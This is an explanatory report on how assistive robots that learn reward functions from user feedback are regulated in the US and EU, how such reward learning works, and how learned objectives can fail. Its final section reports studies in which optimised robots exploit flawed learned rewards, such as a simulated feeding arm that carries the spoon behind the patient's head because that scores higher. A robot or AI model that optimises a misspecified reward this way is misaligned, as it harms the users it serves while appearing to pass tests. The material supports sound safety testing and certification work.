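# Certifying assistive robots that learn their objectives from user feedback

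## What are these robots, and which safety rules apply to them?

Assistive robots help people with a disability, an illness or the frailty of old age to do everyday things, such as eating a meal, picking up a phone, standing or walking. Most of them follow commands from a joystick or a button, or run a fixed program. Researchers have also built robots that infer what a user wants from that person's choices, corrections or demonstrations, and then pursue it. Software usually represents an aim as a reward function, a formula that scores possible behaviours so that the robot can choose the highest-scoring one. If the weights in the formula come from a user's feedback and not from the factory, the robot has a learned objective. The algorithm that turns feedback into new weights is the update rule.

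Under safety law in the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer states what a product is for, shows that it is safe for that purpose, and must then control later changes. American law calls the stated purpose the intended use, and EU law calls it the intended purpose. A robot's learned objective can change in the user's kitchen without a new software release from the manufacturer. How much trouble that causes depends a good deal on which law covers the robot, and two mechanically identical arms can fall under different laws.

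### Five kinds of robot

Feeding robots do one job. Obi, from the Florida company DESĪN, is a tabletop arm that scoops up food and carries it to the diner's mouth. The diner uses switches to choose the food and the pace. DESĪN tested the third-generation model, Obi3, in people's homes for one week. Fairman reported in *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (August 2026) that the average self-feeding difficulty score of 15 people with severe arm impairments fell from 3.80 to 0.60, with no adverse events. The company ran the study and devised the scale, which nobody has validated, so the figures deserve some caution.

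A wheelchair-mounted arm is more general. Jaco, from the Canadian company Kinova, weighs 5.4 kg, reaches 90 cm and lifts up to 1.6 kg. Kinova's *Jaco Assistive robot user guide* describes a joystick as the normal way to control it. The user steers the hand, and software works out how the joints must move. One mode, just for drinking, turns the wrist about the rim of an imaginary glass so that a real glass tips towards the mouth. The market is small. When Kinova had to correct a fire hazard, FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Jaco* (2024) covered 949 arms worldwide.

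Exoskeletons are motorised braces that a person wears. ReWalk, first sold by Argo Medical Technologies, has motors at the hips and knees and enables some people with paralysed legs to walk. Socially assistive robots provide company more than physical help. Paro, a furry robotic seal from Japan, is common in dementia care. Home helpers fetch things and do chores. One example is Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm made by the American company Hello Robot, though its buyers have mostly been researchers.

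### Skill, settings and objective

According to their makers' descriptions, none of these five robots updates a reward function from its user's feedback. Five products are a small sample, and a company could sell such a feature under another name. But there is no confirmed commercial example in 2026, so the certification question concerns laboratory robots that someone may soon want to sell.

Two of the products could be mistaken for robots that learn their objectives from user feedback. Obi3 has a "reward mode", but this is unrelated to a reward function, and Fairman describes it as a way to motivate the diner. Paro's maker says the robotic seal repeats actions that earn it a stroke and avoids actions that earn it a blow. That is learning from user feedback, but on that description the seal's objective (strokes are good, blows are bad) stays as the factory set it, and only its behaviour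 changes.

The Paro example shows why it helps to separate three things that can change in a robot after sale. A robot's skill is how well it performs a task whose goal stays fixed. A feeding robot that drops fewer peas after a software update is more skilled. A robot's settings are values that a person enters and can read back. For example, Kinova's installer sets Jaco's speed limits and the no-go zones around the user's body. Obi has a button for teaching it where to deliver the spoon, and according to School Health's *Obi Robotic Feeding Device* it keeps that position until someone teaches it a new one. The position is also a setting, even though the user supplies it by demonstration.

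A robot's objective defines what counts as doing its task well. In a laboratory example from *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), a user steers an assistive arm by joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but has limited control and spills some in every demonstration. The learning algorithm compares each demonstration with the other motions it assumes the user could have made. If it assumes the user could have made any motion, including a perfectly level one, it treats the spilling as deliberate and learns a reward function that favours spilling. If it assumes the user could only have made similar or clumsier motions, it treats the same demonstration as an attempt to keep the cup level, and the robot learns to carry the coffee better than the user did.

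The same demonstrations on the same arm can produce opposite objectives, depending on an assumption in the update rule. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that overestimates the user's abilities becomes completely confident in the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing.

A tester can check skill by measuring it against the fixed goal, and settings by trying the extremes of the permitted range. A changed objective is harder to test because it changes what the test should have been measuring. The borders between these categories are not perfectly sharp. For example, "move slowly near my face" could be a number that an installer types in, or a weight that an algorithm infers from a month of flinches and corrections. Anyone can inspect the typed number, and it affects only the behavior it specifies, whereas the inferred weight also affects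 what the robot does in situations where the user never gave feedback.

### What certification means

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. This definition is too strict for assistive robots, because manufacturers assess many of them themselves, with no outside check before sale.

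In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class mostly determines the route to market, as the FDA explains in *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. Most Class I devices need no FDA review before sale, but their makers must still register, list the product, label it properly and report injuries. Most Class II devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a comparable device already legally on the market. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence from the manufacturer that the device itself is safe and effective.

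A new type of device with no predicate automatically goes into Class III, however low its risks. Through De Novo classification, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to place a novel device of low to moderate risk in Class I or II instead. Argo filed a De Novo request for ReWalk in June 2013, and a year later the FDA created a Class II category for powered exoskeletons, which it wrote into the federal rules with *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015). The category comes with "special controls", requirements specific to this type of product, which include clinical testing, software verification and hazard analysis, durability tests, and a training programme for the clinician, the user and a companion. Other makers can now use 510(k). Saha's *Powered Exoskeletons Regulatory Background* lists the Indego and Ekso exoskeletons as early examples,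 and RegDataLab's *PHL — Powered Exoskeleton Class II* lists clearances up to Wandercraft's Atalante X in October 2025.

Robotic arms and feeding robots are regulated more lightly. Obi is a Class I "daily activity assist device", a category that covers eating and homemaking aids for medical purposes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Daily activity assist device* entry exempts these products from 510(k). The FDA lists Jaco as a powered hand, which is an "external limb component", and these components are also Class I and exempt (21 CFR 890.3420). The "Class 1" in the title of Jaco's recall notice refers to a separate scale for recalls, on which 1 is the most serious. The FDA's *Assistive Arm Correction* notice put the fire hazard in that category.

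The FDA reviews an exoskeleton before it can be sold, but a robotic arm that feeds people with a spoon is exempt from that review. This matters for learned objectives because the FDA's main tool for approving changes in advance, the predetermined change control plan, is submitted as part of a marketing application, and the maker of an exempt arm doesn't file one. The exemption lapses if a device has a different intended use from others of its type or works by a "different fundamental scientific technology". Someone could argue that reward learning is such a technology, so a manufacturer who added it to a feeding robot would be wise to ask the FDA first.

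The EU counterpart is conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines this as the process of demonstrating that a product fulfils the essential health and safety requirements. For many products the manufacturer does this alone, but for riskier ones it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Manufacturers often rely on harmonised standards, technical standards that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. At the end, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

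The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers assess most Class I devices themselves, but higher classes need a notified body. A powered device is in Class I unless a stricter rule applies. One such rule puts therapeutic devices that exchange energy with the body in Class IIa or higher. It is more likely to cover an exoskeleton that drives a patient's legs as therapy than a feeding arm. Obi3 is CE-marked as a Class I device. Software that drives a device takes that device's class, so adding a learning algorithm to a Class I arm would not, under this rule alone, require a notified body.

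### The test of medical purpose

All of this assumes that the robot is a medical device, which depends on its intended use and not just its mechanics. Under the US definition, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or a function of the body by non-chemical means. FDA staff have illustrated the point with Lego Mindstorms, a robotics construction kit that is optional and low-risk as a toy but, when it drives a rehabilitation device, serves vulnerable people who can be harmed by an error.

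Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) explains that the FDA may treat a product's design as evidence of its intended use, so a manufacturer cannot escape the definition through careful wording alone. For example, it would be hard to claim that an arm with a mouth-height spoon holder and a wheelchair bracket is just a kitchen gadget.

Some products fall into a middle category, "general wellness," which the FDA mostly leaves alone if they are low-risk. In FDA's *General Wellness* (2019), wellness claims included helping people with impaired mobility take part in recreation, as a beach wheelchair does, but not restoring a function lost to disease, as a prosthetic leg does. The FDA replaced that text in January 2026. Under the new version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that only encourages a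 healthy lifestyle is outside the device definition, while for hardware with the same purpose the FDA merely chooses not to enforce the rules. A robot arm is hardware, and a strong one moving near a person's face may well fail the low-risk condition anyway.

The MDR has a similar test. Its list of medical purposes includes "compensation for" an injury or disability, so a robot that treats nothing can still qualify if the manufacturer offers it as a substitute for a hand that no longer works. The evidence of purpose is the manufacturer's own label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation.

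Kinova states different intended uses for two of its robot arms. It describes the Jaco in its user guide as a medical device for wheelchair users with upper-body disabilities. Its 2022 guide to the Gen3 restricts that arm to research and professional use and tells buyers not to use it as an assistance robot for people with reduced mobility. Researchers may study assistive tasks with the Gen3 as long as they run no clinical trial. For EU purposes, Kinova declares the Gen3 to be "partly completed machinery", reasoning that it has no specific application until someone adds a gripper and gives it a task. Whoever does that becomes responsible for the finished machine's conformity and CE mark.

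### One arm, sold twice

Suppose a company sells an arm like Jaco to people with paralysis, then sells the identical arm to the general public as a kitchen helper. In the United States, the first product is a medical device because it replaces the function of a limb. As a powered limb component, it is in Class I and exempt from 510(k). The kitchen helper has no medical purpose, so it is an ordinary consumer product overseen by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which has no general power to approve products before sale. But if the company advertises the helper as a way for people with weak hands to keep house, it starts to look like a homemaking aid for medical purposes, which would make the arm a Class I device again.

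In the EU, the version for people with paralysis is a medical device because it compensates for a disability. Under Article 1(12) of the MDR, a medical device that also meets the legal definition of machinery, and presents a hazard that machinery law addresses, must satisfy the essential requirements of machinery law where those are more specific than the MDR's own. The MDR covers moving parts in general terms, as one of several mechanical risks, while machinery law has separate provisions on starting, stopping, guards and control systems. An arm that could trap a finger has to meet those provisions too, but the MDR procedure covers them, so it doesn't need a second assessment under machinery law.

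Article 1(12) refers to the 2006 Machinery Directive. According to the European Commission's guide to the Directive, the Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027. References to the Directive will then count as references to the Regulation, so a company designing a medical arm today should read the Regulation.

The kitchen helper falls outside the MDR, but machinery law may cover it. It has a motor, linked moving parts and a specific application, which is roughly what the definition of machinery requires. However, the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use insofar as they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives. Jaco runs on 24 volts, too little for the low-voltage directive, but a version with Wi-Fi would be radio equipment. Whether the exclusion applies to that version would then depend on whether a general-purpose arm is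 a "household appliance" in the way a food mixer is, which remains open to argument.

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for robots in close contact with people, draws the same line between the two products. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and wearable assistants. Its successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in mid-2026 and excludes medical and industrial applications. It covers the kitchen helper but not the paralysis aid. The standard is voluntary, but the catalogue entry for the European version, Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482*, links it to both the Machinery Directive and the Machinery Regulation, so it could become a way to gain the presumption of conformity.

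Suppose the kitchen helper learns its objective from feedback. Its owner has a stroke, and over some weeks a family member corrects the arm until it feeds the owner soup. The arm now does what Obi does, though its motors and label are the same and the company has released nothing new. Under the EU test it is still a kitchen machine, because the manufacturer's documents have not changed. In the United States, the FDA could at least ask whether a company that designed an arm to learn whatever its owner teaches it also intended this use. Neither test was designed for a purpose that the user supplies.

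| Regime | What brings a robot under it | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, Class I exempt | Medical purpose, and a low-risk type such as an eating aid or limb component (Obi, Jaco) | The manufacturer |
| FDA, Class II | Medical purpose, and a type that needs special controls (ReWalk) | The FDA, usually through 510(k), or De Novo for the first of its type |
| FDA, Class III | Medical purpose, with high risk or with no predicate and no De Novo order | The FDA, through premarket approval |
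| US consumer product law | Household use with no medical purpose | Generally the manufacturer; the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act after sale |
| MDR, Class I | The manufacturer states a medical purpose, including compensation for a disability, and no stricter rule applies (Obi3) | Usually the manufacturer |
| MDR, Class IIa and above | A medical purpose and a stricter classification rule, such as the one for therapeutic devices that exchange energy with the body | A notified body |
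| Machinery Directive; Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | Powered moving parts joined for a specific application, with no exclusion; for medical devices, only the more specific requirements | The manufacturer, or a notified body for certain listed categories; for medical devices, whoever assesses them under the MDR |
| ISO 13482 | The manufacturer chooses to apply it to a personal care or service robot that is neither medical nor industrial | The manufacturer, or a test laboratory that it hires |

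## How does a robot learn its objective from its user?

A feeding arm can bring a spoon to someone's mouth quickly or slowly, and close to the cheek or well clear of it. People have different preferences, and developers cannot realistically design a separate robot for each person, as *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out for social robots. In reward learning, the developers choose what the robot measures, and the user's feedback determines how much each measurement counts.

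### A score built from features

Engineers call these measurements features. A feature is a number that describes a whole movement, such as its speed or its smallest distance from the face. The software multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R = (speed weight × speed) + (clearance weight × clearance)

Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, both weights start at 1, and the arm has two ways to approach the mouth. Approach A is fast and passes close to the face. Its features are (0.9, 0.3), so it scores 1.2. Approach B is slower and keeps its distance. Its features are (0.4, 0.9), so it scores 1.3, and the robot picks B.

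Research systems use the same kind of sum with a few more terms. *QuickLAP* (2025) scores a simulated pick-and-place task on seven features, including speed and clearance from an obstacle. Engineers need not choose the features by hand. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), Dennler, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 movements of a Jaco arm handing something over. The network reduced each movement to four numbers, which need not match anything a person could name. Either way, feedback changes only the weights. If no feature measures noise, the user has no direct way to teach the arm to be quiet.

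### Learning from a choice

Now the user tries both approaches and says A was better. With weights of (1, 1) the robot had ranked B higher, so the weights should change. How far they should move depends on how surprising the answer was, and that requires a model of how people choose. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(user prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

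If two options have equal scores, the user is equally likely to choose either, and if one has a large lead, the user is almost certain to choose it. The model allows for inconsistent answers because no answer has a probability of exactly zero. Many versions also multiply the scores by a constant, β, which represents how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. With β at 1, the model gives the user a 47.5% chance of preferring A.

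The update rule moves the weights in the direction that makes the user's actual answer more probable. Mathematically, this direction is the gradient of the logarithm of P, and the rule works out as:

new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − P) × (features of A − features of B)

A's features minus B's are (0.5, −0.6), and 1 − P is 0.525. With a step size of 1, the speed weight rises by 0.26 and the clearance weight falls by 0.31. A now outscores B, so the robot switches to A. If the user gives the same answer again, the weights change less, because the model now assigns that answer a higher probability.

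| | Speed weight | Clearance weight | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance that the user prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 47.5% |
| After one answer | 1.26 | 0.69 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 55.5% |
| After two answers | 1.49 | 0.42 | 1.46 | 0.97 | 62.1% |

The new weights also apply to movements the user has never seen. For example, approach C is faster still and passes even closer to the face, with features (1.0, 0.1). At the start it would have scored 1.1, the lowest of the three. After the user's two answers about A and B, it scores 1.53, the highest.

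This rule keeps a single best guess at the weights. Many research systems instead keep a probability for every possible set of weights, and use Bayes' rule to favour the sets that would have predicted the user's answers. The software can then calculate which question would most reduce uncertainty about the weights, and ask it next.

Dennler and colleagues noticed that questions chosen purely for information do not offer better options as the session goes on, so the user sees little sign that the robot is learning. Their algorithm searches for questions that are informative and offer increasingly good movements. They compared it with two older algorithms in a study of 14 people aged 19 to 32, and did not mention any disabilities among them. Each person ranked movements, three at a time, for a Jaco arm and for Blossom, a small social robot that expresses emotions through gestures.

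On a scale from 0 to 8, participants rated how much the robot seemed to adapt at 5.18 with the new algorithm and 4.48 with the purely informative questions. This modest gain is in the experience of teaching, and it doesn't show that the weights were closer to what people wanted. In simulations, where the true weights were known, all the algorithms learned about equally well unless there were many features.

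### Demonstrations, corrections and ratings

A user who can show the robot what to do may not need to answer a long series of questions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from the early 2000s, works backwards from demonstrations to a reward function that would make them good choices. The formula resembles Bradley and Terry's, but its denominator includes a term for every movement the user could have shown, not just A and B. In the spilled coffee example, the assumption about the user's abilities enters the formula through this denominator.

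Jonnavittula and Losey tested that assumption with 10 students, who used a joystick to steer a robot arm through three tasks designed to be impossible to demonstrate perfectly. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. An algorithm that allowed for limited ability estimated the intended weights more accurately than one that assumed the students could demonstrate any motion. The students were standing in for disabled users, whose limitations are more varied than those the joystick imposed.

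Waiting to see what a user can do is impractical, because people trying to teach well rarely give the worst demonstrations they could. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a fairly reliable teacher can either tilt the mug or turn it over completely, the chance of seeing it turned over in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. A robot can also ask for more useful demonstrations. The arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tells the user in plain language which feature its software is uncertain about, then requests a demonstration.

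Users can also correct a robot by pushing it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats the pushed movement as better than the planned one and updates the weights immediately, which changes how the robot does the rest of the task. The update uses the full difference in features, without the factor of 1 − P. If the diner in the example pushed the arm from approach B to approach A, a single update with a step size of 1 would move the weights to (1.5, 0.4), about as far as two spoken answers would. Participants felt that this robot understood their preferences better than one that gave way when pushed but learned nothing.

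Pushes are ambiguous, however. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop may also tilt the cup it is holding, and the software could then learn that tilting is good. One remedy in the same paper lets each push change only one weight. In a task where only one weight was wrong, this protected the weights that were already right but made the wrong one slower to correct. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several pushes together. *QuickLAP* combines the push with what the user says at the time, using a language model to estimate which features the words refer to. Its test phrases range from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!", but for this kind of task it has so far been tested only in simulation.

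Ratings are the simplest feedback to give. In *Using Human Ratings for Feedback Control*, Menner, Neuner and colleagues (2020) applied them to the Lokomat, a rehabilitation robot that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill. Therapists normally adjust its settings by eye. In the study, therapists watched 16 nondisabled people let the robot move their legs, and rated four phases of each person's stride from 1 (safe but unnatural) to 3 (safe and natural). The software learned a reward function from these ratings and used it to suggest changes to the settings. In tests on 10 nondisabled people, it improved the walking pattern within a few adjustments.

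Menner and colleagues used a curved reward function with a peak in the middle, because a step can be too long as well as too short. A plain weighted sum would have worked badly here, since a positive weight on speed always favours more speed, up to whatever limit someone has set. Therapists rated the walking instead of the people in the machine, so the robot learned a professional's idea of good walking, which a patient might not share.

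### Exoskeletons that learn from comparisons

Most people couldn't draw the pattern of forces they would like at their hips during a stride, but they can say which of two patterns felt better. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) optimized the gait of Atalante, a full lower-body exoskeleton, with an algorithm that learned from the wearer's suggested improvements and comparisons between pairs of gaits. A sequel, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), extended the method to more gait settings and tested it on six able-bodied people.

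Later studies tried to ask fewer questions. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, used 12 comparisons with eight healthy people. Each person walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance and 20 seconds with another, then named the better one. The reward function was a weighted sum of six features describing the strength and timing of the assistance. Afterwards, the researchers tested each person's learned favourite against altered versions of it. Most people chose the favourite consistently, but four of the eight did not do so when the researchers altered how quickly the force built up.

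Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to that feature, but twelve answers may also have been too few to learn its weight. Everyone's favourite pushed the leg backwards near the earliest permitted moment. This may reflect a real preference, since other studies have also found that early assistance helps, but it may instead result from the method, because a weighted sum tends to produce extremes whatever the wearer actually prefers.

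A Gaussian process avoids this problem. It directly estimates how much the wearer likes each combination of settings, assuming that similar settings feel similar, so the combination it rates highest can lie anywhere in the range. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to tune six settings of a hip exoskeleton for five able-bodied people. Each session took 20 comparisons and lasted about 21 minutes, including a short check at the end. In that check, participants preferred the learned pattern to a random one 90.7% of the time.

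Comparison with a random pattern is not a demanding test, and people made more mistakes when the two patterns were similar. Walking with the exoskeleton also took about 15% less energy than walking without one, but only two or three of the participants took part in those tests. Liu and colleagues set a safe range for every setting in advance, and the wearer's choices could change the settings only within that range.

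A user's preferences also depend on what they are doing. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) collected preferences from nine healthy adults who used ankle or elbow exoskeletons at different walking speeds or with different loads. Preferences tended to be more alike when conditions were more alike, so answers given at one speed could help predict preferences at a nearby speed. After five trials per condition, sharing answers between conditions raised the correlation with each person's full set of preferences from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Baek and colleagues calculated these gains from recorded data and have not yet shown that sharing helps while someone is wearing the device. In their simulations, sharing made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between conditions.

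All 28 people in the exoskeleton studies from 2020 onwards were healthy or able-bodied. A person with paralysis may have little feeling in the legs, and would then have to judge a gait by other signs, such as balance. It is an open question whether 12 or 20 comparisons would be enough for such a person.

### Feedback in words

Comparing pairs of options can be exhausting for people with severe disabilities. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a Stretch robot fetching things in a kitchen. Each person gave feedback in three ways, in varying order. A questionnaire about speed, distance and notifications took about 4 minutes, and free comments in speech or text took about 6. The third method required 153 comparisons between pairs of settings. Participants had completed about 41 when the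 researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

Participants found comments much less tiring than comparisons. However, comparing every possible pair is unusually laborious, and the exoskeleton studies needed only a small fraction as many comparisons. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons would be too demanding for these users, but they did not test this. The questionnaire was quicker than free comments and about as easy, but someone has to write new questions for each new thing the robot can do.

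In this study, a language model turned each person's comments into a decision tree rather than a reward function. The tree is a set of yes-or-no rules, such as "if the robot is approaching the user, keep a greater distance", that anyone can read before the robot follows them. Two experts checked the 42 preferences the model had inferred and found that the trees represented all of them correctly. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe, although no participant had yet used a robot that followed them.

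A typed correction can also directly change which features the reward function uses, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). This goes further than changing the weights. For example, a user could add a feature for keeping coffee away from electronics. By the end of five tasks, the method had learned the intended reward, while the methods it was compared with got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The participants watched a simulated arm, and the researchers told them which preference to teach. The result therefore shows that people can communicate a preference they already know in ordinary language, which is easier than working out their own.

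Mealtimes are a harder test because so many small choices matter. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) describes software that learns where to put the plate, which dip to use and whether to speak. Over five imaginary meals, its choices moved closer to those of 60 online participants.

### Fitting sessions and learning throughout use

Most of these systems learn in a fitting session. The user answers questions for a few minutes, the software selects a result, and learning stops. Ramella's and Liu's exoskeletons and Shankar's decision trees work this way. Menner's Lokomat finishes learning its reward function, which defines good walking, before a patient arrives. It then adjusts its settings to suit each patient without changing that function.

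Learning throughout use means that any later answer or push can change the weights. The method in *Physical Interaction as Communication* can do this within a single task, and its update rule has no stopping condition. One reason to keep learning is that preferences may change over time, as the 2020 Atalante study notes. The therapists in Shankar's study regretted that the robot would not, for example, send fewer notifications as the user grew more comfortable with it. Disabled people consulted for *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted both a teaching mode to use beforehand and a robot that would adapt during the meal, but they did not want the robot to learn about their disabilities.

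The only home trial among these studies used a fixed objective written by its designers. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) placed a small robot with 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 for an average of 41 days. The robot played mathematics games with the children, and its behaviour changed for weeks as it learned which of five difficulty levels suited each child. Its reward was larger for harder games, but became a penalty of the same size if the child made more than five mistakes.

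The children who completed the tests improved at mathematics, but the robot's contribution is uncertain because there was no comparison group and all of the children were also receiving full-time education and therapy. The trial does show that a robot can keep adapting in family homes for a month. None of the studies described here showed this for a reward function learned from a disabled user.

In the feeding-arm example, a fitting session might end after the second answer. The weights would then stay at (1.49, 0.42), and a tester could record them and check how the arm ranks every approach it can make. If learning continued, that check would hold only until the next feedback. The first answer alone switched the arm from the approach that kept its distance to the one that passed close to the user's face.

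## How can a learned objective be wrong while the robot seems to work?

An assistive robot with a wrong objective can still finish its task, but in a way its user dislikes. It can also pass every test and then misbehave in a kitchen the testers didn't anticipate. Checking whether the food reaches the mouth, or whether the exoskeleton's wearer crosses the room, therefore exposes a bad objective only sometimes. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024) reports one such case in simulated feeding with a Sawyer arm, where a mismatch between the robot's reward and the user's lowered both the success rate and the user's own score for the result. At least six kinds of error can make an objective wrong while the robot seems to work, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

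### Objectives that differ only in new situations

Feedback usually fits more than one reward function. The diner in the feeding example preferred the fast, close approach to the slower one that stayed farther away. That preference fits any weights in which speed counts more than 1.2 times as much as clearance, including weights that reward coming close to the face. If the robot learned weights that reward closeness, it would choose the closer of two equally fast approaches, even if the diner wanted more clearance.

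More feedback does not always reveal which objective is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a robot could learn from unlimited feedback. If the robot stays in the environment where it learned, the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the reward functions that fit the feedback recommend the same behaviour. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the same action has different consequences, perhaps because the user has swapped a plastic cup for a heavy mug. A reward function that fits every demonstration perfectly could assign any score to those actions.

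This worst case assumes that the reward depends on both the action and where it leads. Comparisons between short stretches of movement can leave less ambiguity. If people answer an unlimited number of these comparisons and their mistakes follow the choice model exactly, the comparisons leave the reward undetermined only for movements that were impossible in the original environment.

Since feedback is limited, a practical response is to look for situations in which the reward functions that still fit it disagree. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) does this for engineers who set the weights by hand. An engineer typically finds weights that work in a few test scenes, later encounters a scene where they fail, and revises them. He and Dragan's software treats the weights as evidence about what the engineer wants, valid only for the scenes the engineer has considered. It keeps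 a collection of reward functions that fit this evidence, predicts how the robot would behave under each of them in a batch of new scenes, and proposes the scene that should narrow the collection most.

Fourteen robotics experts tried the method in a simplified driving simulator, where a car had to merge into the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. Over four rounds, the experts arrived at weights that caused fewer violations, such as collisions, when they used the software's scenes than when they used random scenes or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to difficulty, and in one case the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. In some of the scenes that the experts judged worst, the car broke none of the seven rules that He and Dragan used to count violations, because it narrowly avoided hitting something.

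*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to users who answer comparison questions. The software samples several plausible sets of weights and plans the best movement for each. It also alters an imaginary scene, for example by moving the objects on a table, to find the pair of movements whose comparison would be most informative. In simulations and a user study, this method produced more accurate weights from fewer questions than earlier methods.

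A test of task success will reveal this kind of error only if it includes a situation where the candidate objectives disagree. Searching for such situations improves the odds, but He and Dragan do not guarantee that their method will find every bad case. The method also needs a supply of realistic simulated scenes, which they describe as an open problem even for driving.

### Credit for the wrong feature

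A learned reward can predict the user's answers almost perfectly for the wrong reason. Tien, He and colleagues trained a reward function for a simulated feeding arm on 52,326 comparisons, which a program answered using the true reward (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). The learned reward predicted 97.6% of new answers correctly, but an arm that optimised it fed the patient in only 60% of trials, compared with 99% for an arm trained on the true reward.

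The failing arm tended to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward increased as the spoon moved back, even after it had passed the mouth. Hardly any comparisons involved a spoon behind the head, so the data did not correct this error. The faulty behaviour received an average learned reward of 277, compared with 124 for successful feeding.

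Optimisation makes this problem worse, because a robot that searches for the highest score will find behaviours that score higher than they should. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to how well the reward function scores those behaviours. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the answers, some reward functions with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In another experiment, the reward function had no information about the food itself, and the arm brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time.

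A test of task success revealed these errors, although a tester who counted spoon deliveries instead of food eaten would have missed the last one. The test has to use the robot's optimised behaviour, because checking the reward function's predictions would have suggested no problem. It also has to include cases where the coincidence that misled the learner is absent. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated an arm that should pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. The standard method identified the better movement 98% of the time with those colours but 54% after the researchers swapped them, so a laboratory that tested the arm only with a large red cube would have passed it.

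Their remedy is to ask for a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". The software turns the reason into a direction in its internal representation of movements, and training makes the part of the score along that direction account for the choice. This raised accuracy with swapped colours to 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. A program generated both the choices and the reasons, so it is less clear how well the method would work with real people's reasons.

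*Masked IRL* (2025), by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, provides some evidence from a physical robot. In its method, a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the robot's measurements matter. Training then penalises the reward function for responding to the others. If the instruction is just "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding, and in simulation it got this right about 76% of the time. Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations by guiding a real arm as it carried a mug. The movements chosen with this method fell short of the best available ones by 45% less than those chosen with a method that used the instructions without marking measurements. However, the experts were demonstrating preferences the researchers had assigned.

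### A limitation mistaken for a wish

In the coffee example, a user who cannot hold the cup level appears to want it tilted. A robot that learns this will copy the user, so it will pass a test that compares its movements with the demonstrations. It will fail a test that measures the coffee left in the cup, but that test is valid only because the tester can safely assume that people want their coffee. It is harder to judge a case where a user with weak arms always brings the spoon in from the left, because a tester can't easily tell whether the user prefers that route or can't manage any other.

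The robot's own confidence does not help detect a wrong objective. When Jonnavittula and Losey simulated four tasks with users of limited ability, the algorithm that overestimated the users' abilities produced a more confident estimate of the reward than one given their exact abilities. A manufacturer therefore could not rely on the software to flag these cases as doubtful.

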